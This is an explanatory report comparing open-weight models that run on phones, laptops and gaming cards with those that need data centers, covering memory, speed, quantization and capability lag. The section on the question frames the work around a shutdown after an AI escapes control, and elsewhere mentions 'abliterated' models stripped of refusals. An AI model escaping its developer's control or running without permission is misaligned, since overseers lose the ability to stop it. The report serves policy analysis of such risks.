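# Open AI models on consumer hardware compared with open models that need data centers

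## Open models, personal machines and the question of a shutdown

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The download is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer arrives at these numbers by training the model on a great many examples, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types, according to a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Small language models have a few billion parameters, while the largest open ones have more than a trillion.

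Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers use them through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The most capable models available to the public at a given date, known as the frontier, are usually closed.

A model can start out closed and become open. The Chinese company Moonshot first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own website, apps and API. Its announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, set a deadline of 4 November 2026 for publishing the weights. Moonshot met the deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the files were on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models.

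Open-weight releases include less than open-source ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the work. Most well-known open models don't meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the formal open-source definition. Without that recipe, a model is much harder to rebuild from scratch, but people can still run it.

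Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory and starting a program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits the user's text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and produces the answer one token at a time. Developers have made the software easy to set up. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives one short command to install a serving program called vLLM and another to start the model with it. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to fit in any ordinary computer's memory.

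### Why nobody can recall a downloaded copy

The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such a developer can still update the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, cut off a customer, or turn the whole system off. These powers depend on the model staying on the developer's servers. Once users have the weights on their own disks, they can copy, alter or share them, and the developer may never find out.

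Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but this only stops new downloads from that page. As NTIA pointed out, people who already hold the weights can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral officially released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that released models are also hard to repair, because a company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

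The public radio station WYSU (2026) noted that open-weight models on users' own computers also work without the internet, which is one reason nobody has a good picture of how people use them. The same report described "abliterated" models, copies from which someone has removed the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of these models in late April 2026.

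A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that a US ban on a dangerous open model would be effective because people would still have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a ban can reach all of those companies. The point about platforms is fair for a model that few people have downloaded yet, but a ban would do much less about copies already on private disks or file-sharing networks.

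The point about rented servers is stronger, because the weights are of little use without a machine that can run them. NTIA similarly observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centers, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. A government therefore has a far better chance of stopping people from using Kimi K3.1 Pro than from using a model that fits on a phone, even though it can't recall the files for either.

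### From a phone to a rented cluster

How large a model a person can run depends mostly on how much fast memory the machine has. The table lists machines from smallest to largest, with example models taken from rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on AI models. The examples for the phone come from *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, those for the laptop and the gaming card from *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, and those for larger machines from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, which compares open models of all sizes.

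| Machine | Typical memory | Rough price, late 2026 | Example model (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 to 12 GB | $200 to over $1,000 | K2 Horizon 3.7B (3.7 billion) |
| Ordinary laptop | 8 to 16 GB, or 32 GB in gaming laptops | Around $1,000, more with 32 GB | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (15 billion) |
| Desktop with a top gaming card | 32 GB on the card | Over €5,000 for the card alone | Qwen4 35B A3B (35 billion) |
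| Desktop or laptop with large shared memory | 128 GB | Several thousand dollars | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (120 billion) |
| Private server | 192 GB with two workstation cards, more with more cards | Tens of thousands of dollars and up | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion), on four or more such cards |
| Rented cluster | Over 1,000 GB | A few dollars per accelerator per hour | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) |

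In a model name, "35B A3B" means that the model has 35 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active, or used to produce each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model consists of many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Most pairings in the table assume quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. A model that fits may still run too slowly. Its speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory.

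Consumer hardware here means a phone, laptop or desktop that is sold at retail and has at most one gaming graphics card or one pool of shared memory. A home-runnable model is an open-weight model that runs at usable speed on such a machine. In late 2026 that usually means a model with 40 billion parameters or fewer. Large open models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters and normally run on servers.

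A 128 GB machine can hold a mid-sized model, but the extra memory does not guarantee a better one. In November 2026, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, less than a quarter of its size, scored 20.

Consumer hardware can be expensive, especially in 2026. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) found in September that the cheapest RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, cost more than €5,200 in Germany, against a list price of €2,099. In the United States, the card disappeared from online retailers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, and third-party sellers asked as much as $9,500. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries,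 reported in November that graphics cards overall had become 35% more expensive in three months.

Shared memory is the other way to run a big model on a personal computer. In most gaming PCs, the graphics card has a small, fast memory of its own. In the newer designs, the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool of memory, much as they do in Apple's recent Macs. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) lists desktops of this kind, including Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, and a family of RTX Spark laptops that can cost up to $6,000. The best versions of all these machines have 128 GB of memory, while most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB.

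A private server is a machine, or a small group of machines, with several accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) that a firm, a university or an individual owns and runs outside the commercial clouds. Someone thinking of buying one may first rent the same hardware. In *Running Open Models (2026-Feb)*, the developer eordano (2026) was considering buying two RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, with 192 GB of memory between them, and spent two weeks trying out open models on that setup. For the trial, eordano rented the cards by the hour from a cloud company, so the trial would have stopped if the cloud had shut down.

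### The question

People who follow AI often describe open models as a few months behind. This lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this count, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives a looser estimate of less than a year. These figures differ in date and method, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

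These figures all describe the strongest open models of any size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 80 times as many parameters as Qwen4 35B A3B, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Of the twelve models that Artificial Analysis listed in its general comparison of open models in November 2026, only Qwen3.8 27B had fewer than 120 billion parameters. It scored 20 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. There is no census of what people run at home, but given the memory and prices in the table, it is safe to assume that very few households run anything like Kimi.

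A second index from the same company, the Progress Index v1, puts closed models and large and small open models on one scale. The index, which Raschka also used, combines many tests into one estimate of general ability. In early December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the best models of 4 to 40 billion parameters, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, both scored 300, according to Artificial Analysis. The best home-runnable models were thus 37 points behind the best large open model, which was itself 31 points behind the frontier. The phone-sized K2 Horizon 3.7B scored 242 in November. A gap of 37 points could represent a long or short time, depending on how fast the frontier was moving when it passed through that range.

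For most purposes, it hardly matters whether an open model can run on consumer hardware, since a company can rent servers to run a larger one. It would matter a great deal in a data-center shutdown, an emergency order that stops AI work in commercial data centers and cloud services. A government might consider a shutdown if an AI system had escaped its developer's control or if attackers were using AI on a large scale. Closed models would stop, and so would every open model on rented machines. If only personal machines kept running, what people (or an AI system running without permission) could still do would depend on the lag of models that run at home, which may be a good deal longer than the few months cited in headlines.

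That conclusion could fail if small models catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Ackerman thinks local models such as Qwen 3.8 are already "getting pretty close" to the best cloud models for everyday tasks, from coding to managing a calendar, but this is a reviewer's impression and he gives no measurements. If a model that runs at home arrives only a few months after a large open model of equal ability, the distinction between them matters much less. However, the small model may match the large one only on the tests that people happen to run.

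It could also fail because large models can run outside commercial data centers. Mozilla's September 2026 edition, which sorted models by the hardware they need, put the best model for a single server ten index points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics processor 23 points below. Many offices and universities have single servers. Ackerman also mentions PAIR, an Nvidia technology that pools the computing power of several machines on one network, which might let a group of enthusiasts run models that none of them could run alone. How many of these machines a shutdown order would reach depends on how a government writes and enforces it. A university that owns a server with eight large accelerators might keep a model of several hundred billion parameters running throughout the shutdown, and for anyone with a login to that server, the lag would be much closer to the one reported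 in headlines.

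## Which models fit on which machines, and how fast they run

How much memory a model's weights take up follows from a simple rule:

weight memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, takes up 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Quantizing it to about 4.5 bits per parameter shrinks it to about 15 GB, with some loss of capability. At that precision, a phone-sized model with 3.7 billion parameters needs 2.1 GB, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, needs almost 1,600 GB.

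Real files are often a little larger than this because some parts of the model stay at a higher precision. Four-bit versions of Qwen3.8 27B are about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. That is about 5 bits per parameter. Raschka (2026) describes running an 80-billion-parameter coding model at home in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. It took 48 GB on disk, or 4.8 bits per parameter, and 51 GB of memory while running.

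A model's name can understate its size. Qwen4 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters in its main network. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists another 20 billion in "n-gram embeddings", a lookup table for short runs of tokens, and 2 billion that help the model predict several tokens at once. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the main network needs 20 GB and the whole download needs 32 GB, which would fill the largest gaming card. Each token needs only a few rows of the lookup table, so software could probably keep the table in the PC's ordinary memory, if the PC has enough.

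### The key-value cache

The text that a model is working on takes up memory too. When a model produces a token, it looks back at the earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which later tokens use to judge whether this one is relevant to them, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. These numbers don't change as the text grows, so the program saves them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for each new token. The cache's size is:

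cache memory in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel in a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the model, Qwen3.8 27B has 64 layers, 16 of which use full attention with 4 key-value heads of size 256. Each token therefore adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers to the cache, or about 66 KB at 16 bits each.

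| Length of text | Approximate words | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 3,000 | 0.3 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 25,000 | 2.1 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 131,072 tokens | 98,000 | 8.6 GB | 4.3 GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 197,000 | 17.2 GB | 8.6 GB |

The last row is the longest text that the model handles without special settings. At 16 bits, the cache for that much text is larger than the compressed weights, and together they would not fit on a 32 GB card. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the page for a four-bit version made for the 32 GB RTX 5090, reports that the full 262,144 tokens fit on that card when the cache is stored at 8 bits.

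Measured memory use agrees with the formula. Hessling tested the older Qwen3.6 27B on an RTX 5090, using a 19 GB model file and an 8-bit cache for 65,536 tokens, and measured 22.1 GB in use. If the older model has the same layout as its successor, the cache takes up 2.1 GB of that, which leaves about 1 GB for intermediate results.

Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would be if all of them did. The other 48 keep a summary of fixed size, however long the text gets. 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, the page for another compressed version, credits this design for fitting 262,000 tokens on a 24 GB card. Raschka notes that these 48 layers are less precise at retrieving particular details from earlier in the text. The designers therefore kept full attention in every fourth layer.

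*Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that 24 GB of graphics memory is enough for Qwen3.8-27B, 32 GB is comfortable, and 48 GB removes most of the compromises. Machines with shared memory have far more room. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that one DGX Spark, Nvidia's 128 GB desktop, can hold the four-bit model and a cache of 2.56 million tokens.

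### How fast a model can write

A model can't start on a token before it has finished the previous one, and for each token the processor has to work through all the active parameters. It has very little space to keep them close at hand. According to Nvidia, the RTX 5090's main chip has 96 MB of built-in cache, less than 1% of what a 15 GB model needs, so the chip has to fetch nearly all the weights from the card's memory again for every token. This sets a ceiling on speed:

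tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 936 GB per second for the RTX 3090, 1,008 for the RTX 4090 and 1,792 for the RTX 5090. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter takes up 15.2 GB, which the chip has to read for every token, so an RTX 5090 can generate at most 1,792 ÷ 15.2, or 118, tokens per second. Long texts lower this limit because the chip also has to read the key-value cache for every token. With 262,144 tokens in an 8-bit cache, the limit drops to about 75 tokens per second.

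Measured speeds range from about 55% to 80% of the ceiling. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) ran a 17.1 GB version of Qwen3.5 27B on an RTX 3090 and got about 44 tokens per second, 80% of the ceiling of 55. The Hugging Face page lists 80.6 tokens per second for Qwen3.8 27B on an RTX 5090, 68% of the ceiling of 118. Hessling's larger file reached 52 to 55 tokens per second on the same card, 55% to 59% of its ceiling of 94.

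A phone running a 3.7-billion-parameter model reads only 2.1 GB per token, but from much slower memory. Every 10 GB per second of bandwidth allows at most five tokens per second. Assuming a phone has 60 GB per second, its limit is 29 tokens per second. If phones reach the same share of their limit as graphics cards do, the real speed would be 16 to 23 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read.

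Reading speed isn't always the right comparison, because many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Qwen recommends leaving room for up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning. Most questions need far less, but a model that used it all would take 54 minutes at 80 tokens per second and more than three and a half hours at 20. Slow speeds matter less when nobody is waiting. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes leaving the model running on a Mac Studio for ten days to summarize news feeds and file scanned documents.

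Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling, which assumes that each pass through the weights yields one token. A small, fast predictor proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps those that match its own output, so the answer is the same. If two proposed tokens are right, one pass yields three tokens. The predictor can be a separate model or, in multi-token prediction, part of the main one.

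With a separate predictor, the four-bit Qwen3.8 27B went from about 81 to 155.8 tokens per second on the RTX 5090, according to its Hugging Face page. Multi-token prediction sped up Qwen3.6 27B on Bartlett's RTX 3090 from 38 to more than 61 tokens per second. But a poorly suited predictor can slow the main model down, as happened in one test Bartlett cites.

### Mixture of experts

In a dense model such as Qwen3.8 27B, every token uses every parameter. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, each token uses. According to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), Qwen4 35B A3B uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses, and has 3.8 billion active parameters.

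Using only some of its experts for each token cuts the model's work, but not the memory it needs. The next token may use different experts, so all 35 billion parameters have to stay in memory. At 4.5 bits per parameter, they take up 20 GB, but the machine reads only the 3 billion active parameters, or 1.7 GB, for each token. On an RTX 5090, this raises the speed ceiling to about 1,060 tokens per second.

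Actual speeds are well above those of dense models but far below that ceiling. Bartlett reports 156 to 184 tokens per second for Qwen3.6 35B A3B on an RTX 3090, about four times the speed of a dense 27B model. In *267 tok/s local inference on RTX 5090*, a developer who posts as gen reports 171 tokens per second for a similar model with standard software and 267 with multi-token prediction.

| Machine and model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured, without speculative decoding |
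|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 60 GB/s, 3.7B dense | 2.1 GB | 29 | 16 to 23 (estimate) |
| RTX 3090, Qwen3.5 27B dense | 17.1 GB | 55 | 44 (Bartlett) |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3.8 27B dense | 15.2 GB | 118 | 81 (Hugging Face) |
| RTX 3090, Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 1.7 GB | 555 | 156 to 184 (Bartlett) |
| RTX 5090, 35B A3B | 1.7 GB | 1,060 | 171 (gen) |

The RTX 5090 has almost twice the memory bandwidth of the RTX 3090 but ran the mixture-of-experts model no faster, though the comparison is rough because the two testers used different software. At 171 tokens per second, the RTX 5090 takes almost six milliseconds per token, and reading 1.7 GB accounts for only about one millisecond of that. Most of the time must go to other work, such as attention and the overhead of starting many small calculations.

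Mixtures of experts are especially useful on desktops with shared memory, which have plenty of space but less bandwidth than a gaming card. Dense models are slow on these machines. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports on tests of several small desktops by the website StorageReview. The fastest for a single user, a $4,000 Corsair, generated 19.8 tokens per second. Sleeping Robots' *Qwen 3.8 27B on Strix Halo* reports 18 tokens per second on a machine with AMD's shared-memory chip, and only with multi-token prediction, which nearly doubled the speed. A mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters reads about a ninth as much data per token as a 27B dense model.

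The design also suits old hardware. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who put three discarded server cards in a machine that cost $1,042 in total and ran Qwen 3.6 35B at about 100 tokens per second. A $5,399 Mac Studio was slightly faster on short texts but slower on texts of 64,000 tokens or more.

Some software keeps part of the model in the PC's ordinary memory. *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next in Strata on an RTX 4090* (Ganglani, 2026) explains how to run a 125-billion-parameter mixture of experts on one card with 24 GB. The model needs about 70 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so most of the weights must be stored outside the card. Ganglani gives a speed of about 100 tokens per second, provided that the ordinary memory is fast enough. The limit of 40 billion parameters for home-runnable models is therefore a rule of thumb that owners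 of PCs with a lot of memory can exceed.

### Software that holds the hardware back

Tom's Hardware tested Qwen 3.8 27B in September 2026 to find out which hardware and software the model needs to run well. The machines included a desktop with separate graphics cards, a DGX Spark, a Mac Studio and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo. According to the headline, memory capacity alone can't overcome "severe software and inference engine bottlenecks". An inference engine is the program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or vLLM.

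One of these problems involved multi-token prediction, a feature that speeds up a model. The testers switched it on wherever they could, but some machines did not have enough memory for some engines to support it. A card may therefore have room for a model but not for multi-token prediction. Tom's Hardware also warned against judging a machine by its speed with an empty context, since a model doing real work has a long text in its cache.

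Hessling had similar trouble on the RTX 5090. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* describes a plan to reach 85 to 120 tokens per second with speculative decoding in vLLM. Every version of that setup failed on the new card's software, so Hessling used llama.cpp instead and got 52 tokens per second. The 155.8 tokens per second on the Hugging Face page came from the same type of card, but with a later model, a smaller file and a working predictor for speculative decoding.

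Software can also improve quickly. Bartlett describes a test by the website homebrewserver.club, which compared two versions of llama.cpp released five days apart in November 2026. With multi-token prediction on, Qwen3.5 27B sped up from 45 to 68.5 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. Bartlett repeated the test and confirmed the speed, but found that version 1.0 itself had not caused the speedup. A measured speed describes a card and its software at one date, and the same card may run models much faster a few months later.

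### Why long prompts are slow at home

Reading a prompt puts a different strain on the hardware. The whole prompt is there from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to hundreds of tokens. Bartlett's RTX 3090 read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times as fast as it wrote. At this point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives another ceiling:

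tokens read per second ≤ arithmetic operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Nvidia gives the RTX 3090 a peak of 142 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that peak, the card could process about 2,600 input tokens per second with a dense 27B model, and Bartlett's card reached 58% of that speed. The RTX 5090, with a peak of 419 trillion operations per second, could process about 7,800 input tokens per second, or more if it calculates with fewer bits.

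The time needed to process a prompt grows faster than its length, because full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. When a prompt doubles in length, this part of the work quadruples. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a copy of the Hugging Face page, lists an RTX 5090 as taking 8.5 seconds to produce its first token for a prompt of 61,775 tokens, 26 seconds for 121,625 and 90 seconds for 242,686. Its average processing speed fell from about 7,250 tokens per second for the shortest prompt to 2,700 for the longest.

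A 90-second wait is tolerable once, but it's a bigger problem for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by opening files, running commands and reading the results. Agents read far more than they write. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B, running on a home server with two RTX 5090s, processed 224 million tokens of input and wrote 2.25 million in one day.

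The server managed this because it had already processed 182 million of those input tokens and could reuse their keys and values. Without that reuse, a single RTX 3090 at Bartlett's reading speed would need 40 hours to process one day's input. Reuse works only up to the first change in the text. If an agent changes something near the start, or if the cache must make room for another task, the machine has to read everything after that point again. An agent that keeps going back to large, changing files could spend most of its time rereading.

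### Serving many users at once

When one person uses a model, most of the graphics card's arithmetic capacity sits idle while it generates text. A server avoids this waste by batching, which means fetching each weight once and using it to compute the next token for many conversations. Adding conversations raises total output until the chip runs short of arithmetic capacity or of memory to hold each conversation's cache.

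CloudRift's *Optimizing Qwen3 Coder for RTX 5090 and PRO 6000* measured how fast the model runs on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card. The card generated a total of 869 tokens per second with eight simultaneous requests and 1,157 with sixteen. Going up to 24 requests added almost nothing to the total but raised the average wait for the first token from under one second to nearly five.

Server chips can handle more requests at once. With Qwen4 35B A3B, one Nvidia H200 generates about 330 tokens per second for a single request and 2,660 in total for 64, according to oaoage. Each user gets an eighth of the speed, but the cost per token also falls to an eighth. The gain would probably be larger with a dense model, because a mixture-of-experts model has to read more of its weights as requests are added. If each of 64 tokens used eight of 256 experts chosen at random, together they would use about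 87% of the experts, so the chip would have to read most of the model.

Operators can lower the cost per token by serving each user more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison* estimates that Nvidia's B200 server chip processes a million tokens for $0.013 when each user gets 97 tokens per second. At 272 tokens per second per user, the cost is three times as high.

A home user pays much more per token than a customer of a hosted service. An RTX 5090 writing 171 tokens per second at its rated 575 watts uses about 17 cents' worth of electricity per million tokens, at the US household rate of $0.1844 per kilowatt-hour. The purchase price of a €5,200 card adds about €0.32 per million tokens if the card runs nonstop for three years. Few home cards run nearly that much, so the hardware usually adds more. On 5 December 2026, *Qwen4 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed a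 company that charged $0.30 per million tokens written and $0.04 per million read, prices that cover the hardware too.

People can also use batching at home if they have several tasks to run at once. The server with two RTX 5090s generated 141 tokens per second for each of eight simultaneous requests. Small desktops gain less from batching. The best one in StorageReview's test generated 40 tokens per second across eight requests, or five for each. The owner of a gaming card could also share it over a local network. At the speeds CloudRift measured, one RTX 5090 could give sixteen people about 70 tokens per second each, so in a data-center shutdown, many more people could have access to a home-runnable model than own a suitable card.

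## What compressing a model's weights costs in capability

Most models that can run at home fit on a personal machine only when quantized, meaning that their weights are rounded to fewer bits, which loses information. How much capability a model loses depends on the number of bits, the method and the task. At 8 bits, the loss is hard to measure. At 4 bits, the usual choice at home, it is small on most tests but larger on some long tasks. At 2 bits, a model can lose most of its ability to solve hard problems unless its developer trained it for that precision.

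### How the rounding works

To quantize a model, a program splits its weights into blocks, often of 32. In each block it finds the smallest and the largest weight and spaces a fixed number of allowed values evenly between them: 16 values at 4 bits, or 4 values at 2 bits. The scale is the distance from one allowed value to the next:

scale = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^bits − 1)

The program then moves each weight to the nearest allowed value and stores only that value's position in the row, counting up from zero:

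code = (weight − smallest weight) ÷ scale, rounded to a whole number

When the model runs, the chip approximates each weight by multiplying its code by the scale and adding the smallest weight. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes this scheme as one of several in llama.cpp. Simpler ones store only a scale and center the allowed values near zero.

Suppose a block holds five weights that range from −0.30 to 0.45. The scale is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.75 ÷ 3 = 0.25 at 2 bits.

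| Original weight | 4-bit code | Rebuilt from 4 bits | 2-bit code | Rebuilt from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.11 | 4 | −0.10 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.13 | 9 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 |

The average error is 0.008 at 4 bits and 0.044 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, −0.11 and 0.04 also become the same negative number, so the weight that was 0.04 now lowers the result instead of raising it.

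One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for a whole block. If the last weight were 2.70 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.20, and 0.04 and 0.13 would both become 0.10. Small blocks limit this error to a few weights, but every block needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale for each 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is why "4-bit" files often use about 4.5 bits per weight.

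### Better ways to round

Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value is the crudest method. GPTQ, published in 2022, is designed to preserve each layer's output instead of the individual weights. It runs a small set of sample texts through the model. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPTQ minimizes the error layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, this means finding rounded weights Ŵ that make ‖WX − ŴX‖² as small as possible. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel part of the error.

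AWQ, which followed in 2023, protects the weights that multiply the largest inputs, because errors in them do the most harm. Before rounding, it scales these weights up and their inputs down by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but makes the rounding error relatively smaller.

The choice of compression method can affect capability more than a whole bit of precision. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on six reasoning tests for Qwen3-4B compressed to 4 bits. Plain rounding lowered the average by 11.3 points and GPTQ by 0.9, while the AWQ version scored 0.7 points above the original, a difference that is probably noise.

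Another improvement is to give different parts of the model different numbers of bits. The "K-quants" in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, group weights into super-blocks of 256 and compress the scales as well, and some of them use extra bits for selected parts. *GAMMA* (2026) describes software that learns how many bits to give each part. On a set of short tests, Qwen3-14B scored 83.1 with an average of 2.5 bits allocated this way and 81.2 with 3 bits everywhere.

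All of these methods start from a finished model, whereas quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the final weights lose less accuracy when rounded. In a variant called distillation, the compressed model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of its 16-bit original. *Right On Q* (2026) presents a version that trains a low-bit model on text the model itself has generated. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, a 2-bit Qwen3-4B scored 46.6% with this method, compared with 28.3% with an earlier training method.

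GPTQ and AWQ are still in use in 2026, mostly for models that run on vLLM. Owners of recent Nvidia cards can also choose NVFP4, a 4-bit format that the chips support directly. People who use llama.cpp usually download a K-quant, often Q4_K_M. Training a model for low precision costs far more than converting a finished one, so in practice home users depend on the developer to do that training.

### Losses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

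Each test below compares a model at 16 bits with the same model at a lower precision. The 2-bit results come from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), in which Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues compressed two Qwen3 models with GPTQ. Several of the 3- and 4-bit results come from *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), in which Liu, Sun and colleagues tested reasoning models.

| Bits | Model | Test | Score at 16 bits | Compressed score | Source |
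|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of five general tests | 69.5 | 69.4 | Kurt |
| 4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of five general tests | 69.5 | 69.2 | Kurt |
| 4 | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Average of five reasoning tests | 74.5 | 72.7 to 73.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Average of five reasoning tests | 74.5 | 69.7 to 71.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Average of five reasoning tests | 48.7 | 32.1 to 38.1 | Liu and colleagues |
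| 2 | Qwen3-32B | ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 95.2 | 93.4 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 93.0 | 65.0 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2026 (harder competition mathematics) | 70.0 | 16.7 | Alimaskina and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.4 | 17.2 | Alimaskina and colleagues |

Small models lose more capability than large ones when compressed. At 3 bits, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost at least a fifth of its score, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4% to 6%.

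Tests with short questions can understate the damage from compression. When Lian and colleagues compressed Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with AWQ, its average on three general tests, which include choosing the right ending for a short passage, fell by only 3.3 points, but its average on the six reasoning tests fell by 26.8. On the 2025 AIME contest, the model went from 23 correct answers out of 30 to 6. The samples are small, with at most 100 questions per test, but the gap is too wide to be chance. In a long solution, an early mistake can affect many more later steps.

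At 2 bits, the loss sometimes shows up even on short tests. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, dropped from 67.9 to 42.8 on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU when its experts were compressed to 2 bits. At 3 bits, it still scored 64.8.

### Why a 2-bit model may never finish its answer

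Alimaskina and colleagues read the 2-bit models' reasoning and found two common failures. In the first, the model never reached an answer and began repeating itself. In the second, it wrote down an answer, often the right one, but kept checking and restating it until it reached the token limit. On the tests where the models became unstable without collapsing completely, average reasoning length grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200. The 2-bit models produced each token faster but took more than four times as long as the originals to finish.

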